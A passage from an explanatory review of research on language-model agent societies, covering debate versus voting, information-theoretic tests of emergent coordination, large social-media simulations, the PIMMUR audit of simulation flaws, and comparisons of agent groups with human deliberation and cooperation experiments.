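The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them. If correct answers come with better arguments, debate should help. Ferreira and colleagues found that agents corrected mistakes more often than they introduced them. Similarly, Becker's human groups improved because people with accurate estimates held on to them more firmly.

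Some comparisons favour debate. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested GPT-4o on inferring product details that descriptions only imply. With ten model calls per method, debate was right 87.9% of the time and majority voting 86.7%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found a slight advantage for debate on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

A single agent can also do as well as a team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts, giving each the same total allowance of reasoning tokens. The single agent generally matched or outperformed the teams, except with the very smallest allowance. Tran and Kiela argue on theoretical grounds that a message written from what an agent knows can't contain more information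 about the answer than the agent already had. Teams can catch up when one agent handles a long or cluttered context badly.

These results are weaker evidence against simulated towns than they seem. Tran and Kiela assume that a single agent could have all the information, but in a town a nurse knows about the ambulance crews and her neighbour doesn't. Most of the tests also used small models, partly because larger ones already answer such questions nearly perfectly.

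A group can be no more accurate than a vote and still behave differently from one. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's maths test, 83.5% of the Qwen agents agreed on an answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after revising alone. The debate produced conformity, which is a collective effect even though it didn't improve the answers. A march has no right answer, so the researcher wants to know whether the chat changes turnout, which accuracy tests don't measure.

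### Information that only the group carries

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for collective behaviour in the record of what each agent did. His test uses information theory, in which the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit of information.

Suppose a light comes on when exactly one of two switches is up (an "exclusive or"), and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. If you see only one switch, the light is still as likely to be on as off, so that switch gives you zero bits. If you see both, you know whether the light is on, which is one bit. This information is *synergistic*, because it is available only from the two switches together. If the switches always moved together and the light followed them, either would tell you everything,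 and the information would be *redundant*. If the light followed the left switch and the right one did nothing, the information would be *unique* to the left switch. For any two sources,

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}$$

where each source alone gives the redundant part plus its own unique part.

Riedl applied this to a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden total. After each round, the agents learn only whether their sum was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are.

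Suppose ten agents must guess numbers that add up to a hidden total of 153. If everyone halves the remaining range each time, they all guess 25 (too high), 12 (too low), 18 (too high), 15 (too low) and 16 (too high). Then they are stuck, since ten 15s make 150 and ten 16s make 160. To win, they need a mix such as seven 15s and three 16s, so they have to behave differently from one another without arranging it.

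Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also had a character, such as a quantum computing engineer in Berlin. In the last condition, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess and adjust to complement them.

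He then measured how well the agents' current guesses predicted what happened next. One measure takes two agents at a time and asks how much their guesses jointly reveal about the pair's next guesses, beyond what either reveals alone. Another uses the group's error $V_t$, the gap between the sum and the hidden total:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

Here $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess in round $t$, adjusted for the size of the hidden total. A positive $S$ means the group's error predicts its own next value better than the separate contributions of the ten guesses do when added up.

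Some of these scores would be positive by chance, so Riedl recalculated them after shuffling the records in two ways. The first shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which kept every sum the same but no longer tied each guess to the agent who made it. If a score fell after this shuffle, it depended on stable roles, such as one agent regularly guessing low. The second shuffle reordered the rounds, which kept each guess with its agent but removed the original timing. If a score fell after this one, it depended on how the agents adjusted from one round to the next.

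Groups in all three conditions showed some synergy. Agents with personas differed more consistently from one another than plain agents did, and those also told to think about the others differed most. But the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error better than chance only in this last condition. Riedl concludes that these agents had complementary roles directed at the goal, while the other groups had synergy that was not directed at any goal.

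The agents exchanged no messages and were linked only by the shared feedback. This still counts as interaction because one agent's guess can change what the other nine read next.

The evidence has several weak points. The agents with complementary roles did not win significantly more often than the others. They also had the weakest synergy by the pair measure, which was significant in 18% of their groups, compared with 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups. By the group-error measure, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a test that 5% should pass by chance, so the claim depends on combining hundreds of groups. No groups received the instruction without personas, so we don't know whether it would work alone. Shuffling the records also doesn't show what would happen if the link between agents were cut, which in this game would mean giving each agent the feedback from some other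 group.

Thinking about others can also keep agents from settling on a guess. Agents running on Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often got stuck when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. They wrote that the other players might have changed their guesses, then reread the instructions and started again. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it.

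### Should claims of emergence rest on this measure?

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers need a common definition of emergence. Researchers call a system emergent when a team beats its members, when a model gains an unexpected ability, or when a person and an AI system succeed together after failing separately. Without a common definition, nobody can compare these claims or show that one is false. Under Riedl and Rosas's criterion, a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry synergistic information about the outcome of interest, meaning information available only from the parts taken together. Perfectly synchronised copies therefore can't produce emergence, because each provides the same information as the others.

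The criterion is clear but hard to measure reliably. Estimates of information from small samples are biased upwards, because a few observations nearly always contain accidental patterns. Even after Riedl reduced every guess to "high" or "low", two agents' current and next guesses could combine in 16 ways, while a 15-round game provides only 14 transitions between rounds. He corrected for this bias, but some results depended on the details of the analysis. With three categories instead of two, the agents told to think about others showed no pair synergy under one correction, but were the only ones to show it under a stricter one.

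The answer also depends on how one defines redundancy. The equation has four unknown parts, but the data supply only three quantities, so a researcher has to add a rule. A common one sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. For a light that comes on only when both switches are up, this rule gives 0.50 bits of synergy, while another that Riedl and Rosas describe gives 0.31. They consider no rule best for every purpose and advise checking a result with more than one rule. The researcher must also choose what counts as a part, which outcome matters and how far ahead to predict.

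The calculation is impossible for large groups because the number of kinds of information to separate grows so quickly. There are 4 with two sources, 18 with three, 7,579 with five, and more than 7.8 million with six. Riedl therefore based two of his measures on pairs and triples of agents, so they can't detect synergy that needs four or more. His group-error measure covers all ten agents and can detect such synergy, but redundancy among the agents lowers the score and can hide it. For a town of 1,000, only summary measures are practical.

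The synergy criterion may also be too narrow for simulating crowds. Once every agent in the naming game says M in every round, nothing is left to predict, so the measured synergy is zero. Yet the agents agreed on M by interacting, and isolated interviews would not have revealed that agreement. A riot in which people copy one another would probably show up mostly as redundancy. Synergy is therefore good evidence of collective behaviour, but a group without it may still behave differently from pooled individuals.

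### Changing a rule

To identify the process that produced a group's behaviour, researchers can change the proposed cause and see what happens. Comparing the group with a pool or measuring synergy does not identify that process. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) test a cause by adding one sentence to every agent's description and comparing the result with a run that is otherwise set up the same way. They choose the outcome to measure and predict the direction of the effect beforehand.

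In one version of Schelling's problem, 32 households live on a mid-twentieth-century American block. With no added rule, 5.8% of white households and 3.4% of Black households left per half-year. When every description also said that the family would rather not live mostly among people unlike themselves, the rates rose to 11.2% and 5.2%. The gap grew from 2.4 to 6.0 percentage points, so the preference was enough to increase segregation on this simulated block.

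However, a sentence can change a simulation because of its wording rather than the idea it expresses. In a game where players contribute to a common pot, Liu and colleagues tried 26 ways of saying that a player dislikes earning less than others. Half of them pushed contributions in the opposite direction from the prediction. A sentence about matching what one expects others to give lost two thirds of its effect when they moved it from the end of the description to near the beginning.

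One experiment tested whether cooperation spreads from person to person. Sixteen agents played the contribution game at tables of four and changed tables each round, so that no two met twice. Between rounds, they saw what the others at their last table had given. A sentence telling the agents that they tend to do what those around them were doing raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits, from 5.93. The increase was already there in the first round, before anyone had seen anyone else's contribution, so it is not evidence that cooperation spread by imitation. The agents presumably read the sentence as a hint to be generous.

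Imitation might still have added something in later rounds. To find out, Liu and colleagues would need to interfere with the information between rounds, for instance by blanking the screen in half the runs. This would apply the cut-links test to a single link. If contributions stopped spreading in those runs, imitation would be part of the explanation within the simulation. Real players might still be cooperating for some other reason, since different rules can produce the same pattern.

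## Do interacting language-model agents behave like human groups?

Simulated residents who talk to one another can produce outcomes that separate interviews miss, but a real town might behave like neither the talking agents nor the pooled interviews. To find out, researchers need *validation*, checking a simulation's output against data about real people that they did not use to build it. Researchers have done very little validation of this kind on the best-known simulated town.

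In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 agents into Smallville, a town in the style of the computer game The Sims. Each agent started with a paragraph about its job and relationships. The program kept a written record of everything each agent experienced, and ChatGPT used entries from it to draw general conclusions and plan the agent's day.

The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, the intention to run for mayor. After two simulated days, 13 agents knew about the party and 8 knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers traced each case to a conversation in the agent's record. Isabella's invitation reached 12 agents, and five of them turned up. Of the seven who stayed away, three had other commitments and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

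Interviews on the first morning could not have predicted the attendance, because only Isabella had heard of the party. Nobody held the same party in a town of 25 real people, so we don't know whether it is realistic that 13 agents came to know about it. The study compared agents with people only in individual interviews, where a hundred evaluators ranked the answers by believability. The full agents beat versions with parts of their memory switched off, as well as crowdworkers who had watched a replay of an agent's life and answered in character.

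Convincing answers from individual agents are weak evidence that a simulation will accurately show how fast news spreads or how many guests come to a party. The agents were also too agreeable. Isabella, for instance, rarely turned down other agents' suggestions for the party. In a simulated march, too many such agents would probably take part.

### Up to a million agents

Later platforms are much bigger. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates X and Reddit with up to a million agents. The program shows each agent a selection of posts, and the agent picks from 21 actions, such as liking, reposting, following or doing nothing. Each agent also has a probability of being active in each hour of the day. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that only some agents are active at a time and that some actions need no call to a language model. AgentTorch simulates 8.4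 million people by asking a model about types of people, such as an age group, much as Simulmatics used 480 types of voter.

The simulated Reddit ranks posts by a formula that the real site has disclosed. If a post has $u$ upvotes and $d$ downvotes and appeared at time $t$, in seconds, its score is

$$h=\log_{10}\max(|u-d|,1)+\mathrm{sign}(u-d)\,\frac{t-t_0}{45000}$$

where $t_0$ is a fixed starting date. Ten times as many net upvotes add one point, and so does appearing 45,000 seconds later, which is 12.5 hours. So a post with a net 100 upvotes ranks level with one that has a net 10 but is 12.5 hours newer. This rule decides a good deal about who can influence whom, and agents that simply message one another would have nothing like it.

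Yang and colleagues tested their simulation against 198 real rumours from Twitter, each with a record of how it spread among 100 to 700 users. They gave the agents those users' profiles, connections and past posts. They also compared the agents with people in a published study of how existing votes affect later ones. The simulation reproduced the general trends in how rumours spread, but the agents were more influenced by existing votes than people were.

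Yang and colleagues' software can run a million agents, but their experiments on the effect of group size stopped at tens of thousands. Researchers can use the rumour records to check a simulation of a few hundred users, but not one of a million.

The choice of language model may matter more than the size of the group. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran 595 simulations of a social network while varying seven design choices, including the number of agents, who followed whom, and whether a biased news account was present. The language model had the largest effect, and the news account had no measurable effect. Fine-tuning one model on real social media posts made its agents change their survey answers almost four times as often. The researchers had no human data on these changes, and they warn readers not to use them to judge which settings are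 more realistic. In their only test of realism, a program trained to tell simulated threads from real ones was right about 96% of the time.

### Six ways to undermine a simulation

*The PIMMUR Principles*, the audit that introduced the term "pseudo-interaction", checks how common such problems are. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers. PIMMUR is an acronym of the audit's six criteria. The percentages exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

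| Criterion | What a study has to do | Studies that did |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Give agents different backgrounds, such as ages, personalities or roles | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Let what one agent does affect another | 92.6% |
| Memory | Let agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Avoid telling agents to show the behaviour under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Keep agents from recognising the experiment | 37.7% |
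| Realism | Compare the results with human data, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Of the studies, 91.1% failed at least one criterion and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. The rest passed every criterion the auditors could judge but did not report enough to be judged on all six.

Lack of interaction was rarely the flaw, partly because the audit only included studies with interacting agents. The 92.6% figure therefore doesn't apply to the many studies that question simulated people one at a time. More common flaws were telling agents how to behave, using an experiment the agents could recognise, and not checking the results against people.

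The 91.1% figure is rough, though. The auditors had six language models judge whether a study's instructions steered the agents. On a sample of studies, the models' agreement with a human judge averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A study failed on unawareness if at least three of the six models could work out its purpose from the instructions, but a model that can name an experiment when asked won't necessarily behave differently in it. Still, the models named the purpose in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% in a smaller pilot with older models, so the problem may be growing.

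The audit's reproductions are better evidence, because they show what happened when the auditors removed a flaw. Besides rerunning studies of herding, friendship and network growth, the auditors repeated a simulation of fake news. Two agents start with a false story, and in each round the agents talk to random partners, reflect, and decide whether to believe it. The original instructions said that people often show confirmation bias and that "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". The share of agents who believed the story was 56.1% with that passage and 32.8% without it. When the auditors reworded the prompts, the gap shrank to 16 points.

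The auditors also repeated a game of telephone, in which 15 agents pass a message along a chain. The original instructions told agents to be as accurate as possible. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the message drifted from its starting version significantly faster, and the drift was not reliably different from that of agents told to be as inaccurate as possible.

In both cases, the original result depended on a sentence that more or less instructed agents to produce it. But these tests compare simulations with one another, so they can't show whether 56% or 33% is closer to what people would do. Without the instruction, agents often used the model's general knowledge to reject the story, for example because hurricanes don't form at the equator. Fewer members of a real group would know that.

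### Four people and their four copies

The most direct way to settle such questions is to give people and agents the same task. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each group had one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified, and participants privately rated their agreement with a statement on it from 1 to 6. Each member then met the other three one at a time. Before each meeting, both people wrote a short public post, and then they chatted for four minutes. At the end, everyone privately rated the statement again.

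The researchers then built an agent for every participant from that person's demographic details, first rating, reason and first post, and ran the discussions again. The people's private ratings came slightly closer together: the standard deviation within a group fell by 0.10 on average. In groups of agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, it fell by 0.34. One participant began by saying that mainstream news was biased and owned by billionaires, and still said so in the last round. This person's agent said it had changed its mind and moved its rating from 1 to 6.

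Chuang and colleagues suggest that the agents respond too strongly to their partners, because the agents moved towards a partner's opinion more consistently than people did. Another possible reason is that the model pulls every agent towards the same opinion. An agent at 1 with a partner at 5 would then move towards the partner even if it ignored the partner's messages. The cut-links test can distinguish these explanations.

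Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, put groups of six agents, three on each side, through three rounds of debate on Korean policy questions. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides. The transcripts looked like good discussions, with respectful replies that increasingly responded to other speakers. But when the same agents wrote their speeches without seeing anyone else's, the groups reached nearly the same final positions in five of the six models. The final split also depended little on whether a group had started balanced or unanimous.

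The same study has a human benchmark, a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues made 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents, including their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming, among those who took a side, for the real panel and two of the six models.

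| | At the start | After reading | After discussion | After writing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-luna agents | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash agents | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real discussion hardly changed the panel's view. With all six models, most agents ended up in favour of halting construction, regardless of where they started, and the result was much the same without any discussion. The models could state the real result when asked directly, but using a fictional name for the plant did not bring the agents closer to the panel. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the real session lasted three days and included experts and moderators.

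In a further test, the researchers gave agents an argument against their position and varied who had supposedly made it. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source. When it was attributed to the agent itself, as a previous statement, 81% to 93% switched, so these agents seem to be influenced mostly by statements attributed to themselves.

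That isn't true of all agents. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave ten agents firm opposing views on electric-vehicle subsidies and questioned them over 20 rounds. Without discussion, no agent changed sides in any of the five models tested. With discussion, 40% of Claude Opus 5 agents changed sides, while GPT-4.1 agents remained in two camps. Discussion mattered here, perhaps because the agents' descriptions kept their views fixed until another agent argued with them. Jang and colleagues likewise found that a one-line reminder of an agent's starting position sharply reduced how much its opinion shifted.

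When agents began with a milder mix of views, Claude Opus 5 agents came to agree slightly more closely without discussion than with it, while GPT-4.1 agents grew further apart when left alone. The choice of model could therefore determine whether a simulated town became polarised or harmonious.

*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these influences statistically and also finds that agents move towards a position built into the model as well as towards their partners. Agents whose answers were more uncertain changed more. In this respect they resembled the students in Zurich, who were less affected by others when they were confident.

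Making agents more stubborn would not be a good remedy, because people sometimes change their minds a great deal, as Republicans at the Texas meeting did on immigration. A good simulation would have to reproduce that large shift as well as the very small one in Korea. Training on human discussions is more promising. After Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on transcripts from other groups, the fall in standard deviation shrank from 0.34 to 0.06, close to the human 0.10. Fine-tuning also helped on topics not in the training data. The agents still made larger errors when continuing from their own messages than from real ones, which is discouraging for longer simulations.

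### The right curve from the wrong players

A group of agents can match a human group's overall behaviour even if the individual agents don't behave like individual people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language-model agents to repeat a large human experiment on cooperation. Players are linked in a network. Each player chooses once per round whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applies to all their neighbours. Two neighbours who cooperate earn 7 points each. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both defect, neither gets anything.

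Human cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. The researchers tried nine open models, which behaved very differently from one another, and chose the one closest to the human results, a version of Llama 4. Its agents reproduced this pattern. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, they cooperated in 29% of rounds on average, compared with 37% for people. But cooperation rates varied less between agents, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17 for people, and the agents responded differently than people did to what their neighbours had just done.

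Choosing the best of nine models makes a match less impressive, since one of them was likely to come fairly close. The agents' variation was much closer to the human level (15 points against 16) on a network where some players had two neighbours and others up to 16. This fits the idea that copies of one model can stand in for a population when the differences come from people's circumstances. However, when the program shuffled the neighbours every round, the agents again varied far less than people.

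Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought the round-to-round fluctuations closer to those of human groups on the fixed networks, but it did not correct how the remaining agents reacted to their neighbours.

People also develop roles that agents may not. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares human and LLM groups in a game much like Riedl's, where members' guesses must together reach a target. As human groups got closer, many members stopped changing their guesses, which made it easier for the others to adjust. In large groups, 19% of people kept the same guess for a whole game. No agent did so in any condition. Agents changed their guesses in every round more often than people did, and the LLM groups tended to overcorrect.

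### Do agents need something to lose?

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, attribute several of these failures to agents having no stake in the outcome. They accept that groups of agents produce emergent patterns, but point out that four simple rules also produce them in the Game of Life.

Downes and colleagues start from an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with a lot of computing power eventually beat methods that rely on hand-coded human knowledge. For example, a chess program that searches millions of positions beats one full of expert rules. They reply that both methods in Sutton's examples were built for the same job, which isn't true when a language model replaces Schelling's residents. Schelling's agents were crude, but each had preferences. The model learned to predict text, and it gains or loses nothing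 from the events it describes. It therefore doesn't face the problem of cooperation, which arises only for someone who could do better by not cooperating.

They tested part of this in a pilot with 540 agents from three families of models. Groups of four shared a store of materials that refilled over time, and each agent asked for between 0 and 36 units in each of eight periods. For some agents, the materials had no later use. Others started with a reserve of 50 units, which grew with the materials they received and shrank by 20 each period. The program removed any agent whose reserve ran out. To last all eight periods, an agent had to request at least (8 × 20 − 50) / 8 = 13.75 units on average.

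Afterwards, each surviving agent stated how much it would take for each of ten levels of use by the others. When others took little, Llama and Nova agents with a reserve asked for 12.1 and 8.8 units less than those without one, and their requests were just above what they needed to survive. Claude agents gave similar answers with or without a reserve. No agent in any condition was a free rider, meaning one that takes the maximum whatever the others do. In a well-known human experiment with a different game, about 30% of people were free riders. Between 22% and 32% of the agents with a reserve went bankrupt, even though they could have asked for more.

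The pilot has a serious flaw, which Downes and colleagues admit. The program granted every request in full and the store could not run out for good, so no agent could affect what another received. Agents had nothing to free-ride on, so the absence of free riders is to be expected whether or not agents lack stakes. The bankruptcies are more interesting, since these agents held back at their own expense and helped nobody. But the instructions had described a shared store, so restraint was reasonable given what the agents had read.

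The reserve also changed several things at once, giving agents a running balance, a sum to work out and the threat of removal. Downes and colleagues note that a fair control would show agents the same balance without removing anyone.

Other evidence doesn't fit the theory neatly. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' chosen agents cooperated less than people in a game where players' choices affected one another. Downes and colleagues themselves cite a study in which reasoning models became free riders in a public goods game. They answer that better reasoning makes a model follow whatever payoffs are stated in the prompt, which isn't the same as having payoffs of its own. This answer makes the theory harder to refute, although they accept that it would count against the theory if reasoning models moved away from the stated incentives.

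They also propose that simulations without stakes may be adequate for conventions, the spread of news and changes of opinion, but not for cooperation, bargaining or collective action. The hospital march would need stakes, because each resident could stay at home and still benefit if the hospital survived. The first list seems too broad. Chuang's and Jang's groups were discussing opinions, with nothing to gain by cheating, and the agents still behaved unlike people, so a lack of stakes can't be the whole explanation.

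### Better worlds or better tests

Li and Tao hold that surroundings often shape a group more than talk does, so they put more of the blame on the simulated environment. A simulation that contains only conversations can represent a ban on marches only as a sentence in a prompt. They propose building the rules, resources and channels of information explicitly. In a well-built environment with real conflicts of interest, Li and Tao would expect agents to behave more like people, while Downes and colleagues expect them to fail until developers train them on the consequences of their own actions. The pilot can't show which prediction is right, since its environment was inadequate by either standard.

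Wu and colleagues think the individuals matter less, since some collective patterns appear even when the simulated members are unrealistic. They advise researchers whose agents vary too little to claim only the general pattern, not its exact size. This is sensible when explaining how something could happen, but predicting what a new policy would do is riskier. Suppose a simulated town matches the turnout at last year's march because its agents tend to go along with whatever their neighbours propose, while the real residents marched because they feared losing the hospital. If the council now promises to keep the emergency department open, many real residents may stay at home, while the simulated ones may still march. *Bias Cascade* (2026) lists reaching the correct outcome through the wrong process among the known risks of social simulation.

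Checking simulated groups against human behaviour in more than one way is useful. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports that researchers who simulate social media commonly compare their output with data from Twitter or Reddit, and others have compared agents with people in trust games and group estimation. Few have matched simulated and human groups person by person, as Chuang and colleagues did. A match to existing data is less convincing when the model's training data may have included a description of the experiment.

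*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) takes a stricter approach. The researchers first adjusted their agents until the agents reproduced the results of human experiments on punishing strangers who treat others unfairly, and on gossip and exclusion from a group. They then used the agents to predict the results of experiments that nobody had run. When the paper was published, they had not tested those predictions on people.

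## Can social influence be written into the interview itself?

Simulated conversations cost a lot to run, and the agents in them often don't influence one another the way people do. A researcher could instead account for influence by interviewing each resident separately, as before, and asking whether they would march if 50 people were going, or 200, or 500. A short program could then calculate the turnout from the 1,000 sets of answers by counting who would march and using that count to determine who else would join.

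An interview can find each person's threshold, the number of others who must act before they would, by asking enough conditional questions. Economists have asked real people such questions for decades. Granovetter's riot model then turns the list of thresholds into a number of rioters.

### A table instead of an answer

In 1967 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced the *strategy method*, in which the experimenter asks players beforehand how they would react to each thing the others could do, instead of waiting to see how they react to what the others actually do.

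Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) adapted the method in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* to a public goods game. Each of four students had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. If $g_i$ is student $i$'s contribution, the student earned

$$\pi_i=20-g_i+0.4\sum_{j=1}^{4}g_j$$

As in the game that Park and colleagues used, each token given to the project benefits the group but leaves the giver worse off. If everyone gave everything, each would earn 32 instead of 20.

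Each student first chose a single contribution, then filled in a 21-row table with what they would give for each average, from 0 to 20, that the other three might contribute. A die roll picked one member of each group whose table would count, while the other three made the contributions they had first chosen. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8, an average of 6, and the fourth student had written 5 in the row for 6. The fourth student then gave 5, and the project received 23 tokens. Any row could cost a student real money, so students had a reason to fill in all of them honestly.

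None of the 44 students saw anyone else's choice, so these were separate interviews. Twenty-two gave more when the others gave more, though mostly a little less than the others' average. Thirteen wrote zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others' average up to 10 tokens, then gave less as it rose further, like Granovetter's cautious rioter, who leaves when the crowd gets too big. The other three fitted none of these patterns.

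The students' single contributions averaged 6.7 tokens. An ordinary interview would have collected only that figure, which does not indicate what would happen if group members could watch one another and play again.

### Letting the tables react to one another

In an invented group of four, Ana never gives anything. Ben gives the average of what the others gave. Carl gives two tokens less than that, but never less than zero. Dora matches the others up to an average of 10, and above that she gives 20 minus their average. In round 1, Ben, Carl and Dora give 12 tokens each. In every later round, a program averages what each player's three partners gave in the previous round, rounds the result to a whole number and looks up the player's response.

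| Round | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 22 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 3, for example, Ben's partners had given 0, 6 and 8 in round 2, an average of 4.67, which rounds to 5, so he gives 5. Contributions have settled when each player is already giving what they would give in response to the others' current contributions. If $f_i$ is player $i$'s table and $\bar g_{-i}$ is the rounded average of the other three, the condition is $g_i=f_i(\bar g_{-i})$ for all four players. This condition plays the same role as $F(r)=r$ in the riot.

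If a second Ben replaces Ana and also starts at 12, the decline is much slower. The four still give 23 tokens in total in round 10, and their contributions settle only in round 20, when Carl gives nothing and the others give one token each. This group has no free rider, but contributions still fall because Carl gives two tokens less than the average, which lowers it a little. The others match the lower average, and Carl then goes two below that.

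Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, checked whether real groups follow their members' tables. They had 140 students fill in the tables and also play ten rounds of the game, with new partners each round. Half of the sessions began with the tables and half with the rounds. Contributions fell in all six sessions. Before seeing each round's result, the students estimated what their partners would give, so the researchers could compare what each student actually gave with the amount in the student's table for that estimate.

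Students whose tables predicted larger contributions did tend to give more. But contributions also followed the students' expectations directly, beyond what the tables implied, so the tables understated how much people respond to one another. The students' expectations moved only part of the way towards what they had last seen, whereas Ana's group expects the last round to repeat itself. Simulations by Fischbacher and Gächter show the same main result as the example, that contributions decline even if everyone is willing to cooperate but gives slightly less than the others.

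Language-model agents can fill in such tables too, and Downes and colleagues had theirs do so in the pilot with the shared store. The entries will depend on wording, though. People gave an average of 60% of their tokens in a public goods game called "Teamwork" and 40% in one called "Taxation". In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), agents gave more than people under the first name and less under the second, so the name affected agents more. The agents in that paper also gave more when contributions were visible, as people do. A researcher who wants that effect in her tables has to tell each agent who will see its choice.

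### Every possible memory

A table of 21 rows is enough for the students' game because a player needs to know only one average about the others. Agents in the naming game have more information, but still a limited amount, so Flint and colleagues put a whole model's behaviour into a table and ran their large groups from it.

With two words, an encounter has four possible outcomes, and an agent remembers up to five encounters, so the number of possible memories is

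$$1+4+4^2+4^3+4^4+4^5=\frac{4^6-1}{3}=1365$$

where the 1 is the empty memory at the start. The researchers wrote out the prompt for each of the 1,365 memories. The prompt made the model give its word before any explanation, so the word always came at the same place in the reply. At that place, a model computes a score for every possible next piece of text. The researchers kept only the scores for the two words, $w_M$ and $w_Q$, and turned them into a probability of saying M:

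$$q=\frac{e^{w_M/T}}{e^{w_M/T}+e^{w_Q/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, set to 0.5. If M's score is 0.1 higher than Q's, the agent answers M 55% of the time. Reading the scores takes much less computation than asking the same question hundreds of times and counting the answers.

From then on, the simulation didn't need the language model. The program picked two agents, looked up the probability for each one's memory, drew a word for each, and updated both memories. Flint and colleagues used 100,000 simulated groups for some of their measurements. With 1,000 agents and ten rounds per group, those groups would require two billion choices, far too many to request from a model one at a time. They also ran groups of agents on the models directly, and the results agreed closely with those from the table.

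The agreement makes sense because other agents can affect an agent only through the text in its prompt. Given the same memory, an agent will choose with the same probabilities whether real partners produced that memory or a researcher typed it in. So although groups of GPT-4o agents could develop a strong preference that no single agent had, separate conditional interviews and the rule for who meets whom were enough to predict it, as one would expect from Epstein's argument.

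The table grows very quickly with more words or longer memories. With ten words instead of two, each encounter has 100 possible outcomes, which makes about ten billion possible memories. With two words and ten remembered encounters, there are about 1.4 million. Giving each of 1,000 residents a different persona would also take about 1.4 million entries, because each persona needs its own 1,365. That many short requests is probably affordable.

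The method can't handle open conversation because there are too many possible messages. If every message were exactly ten words long and used a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there would be $10^{30}$ possible messages, and nearly all the memories in the table would never occur. Even when Flint and colleagues let agents add only short reasons for their choices, the cost limited them to fewer group sizes and less precise results, and the outcomes were harder to connect to their equation. To apply the method to a neighbourhood chat, a researcher has to replace the chat with a short description of what matters in it.

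### Counts of what others chose

The shortest way to describe social influence in a prompt is with a count, such as "10 others chose A". Such a prompt costs no more to run than an isolated interview, and the count is easy to vary. *The PIMMUR Principles*, which calls such designs pseudo-interaction, repeated two studies of this kind with live exchanges in place of the counts.

One was a study of herding by Cho and colleagues, in which an agent answers a multiple-choice question after reading how many other agents picked each option. In the auditors' version, the agent instead had to work out what the others thought by talking with them for four turns. These other agents had been told to favour a particular answer. The auditors ran both versions with GPT-4o-mini on 198 hard science questions and 1,954 questions about everyday social situations.

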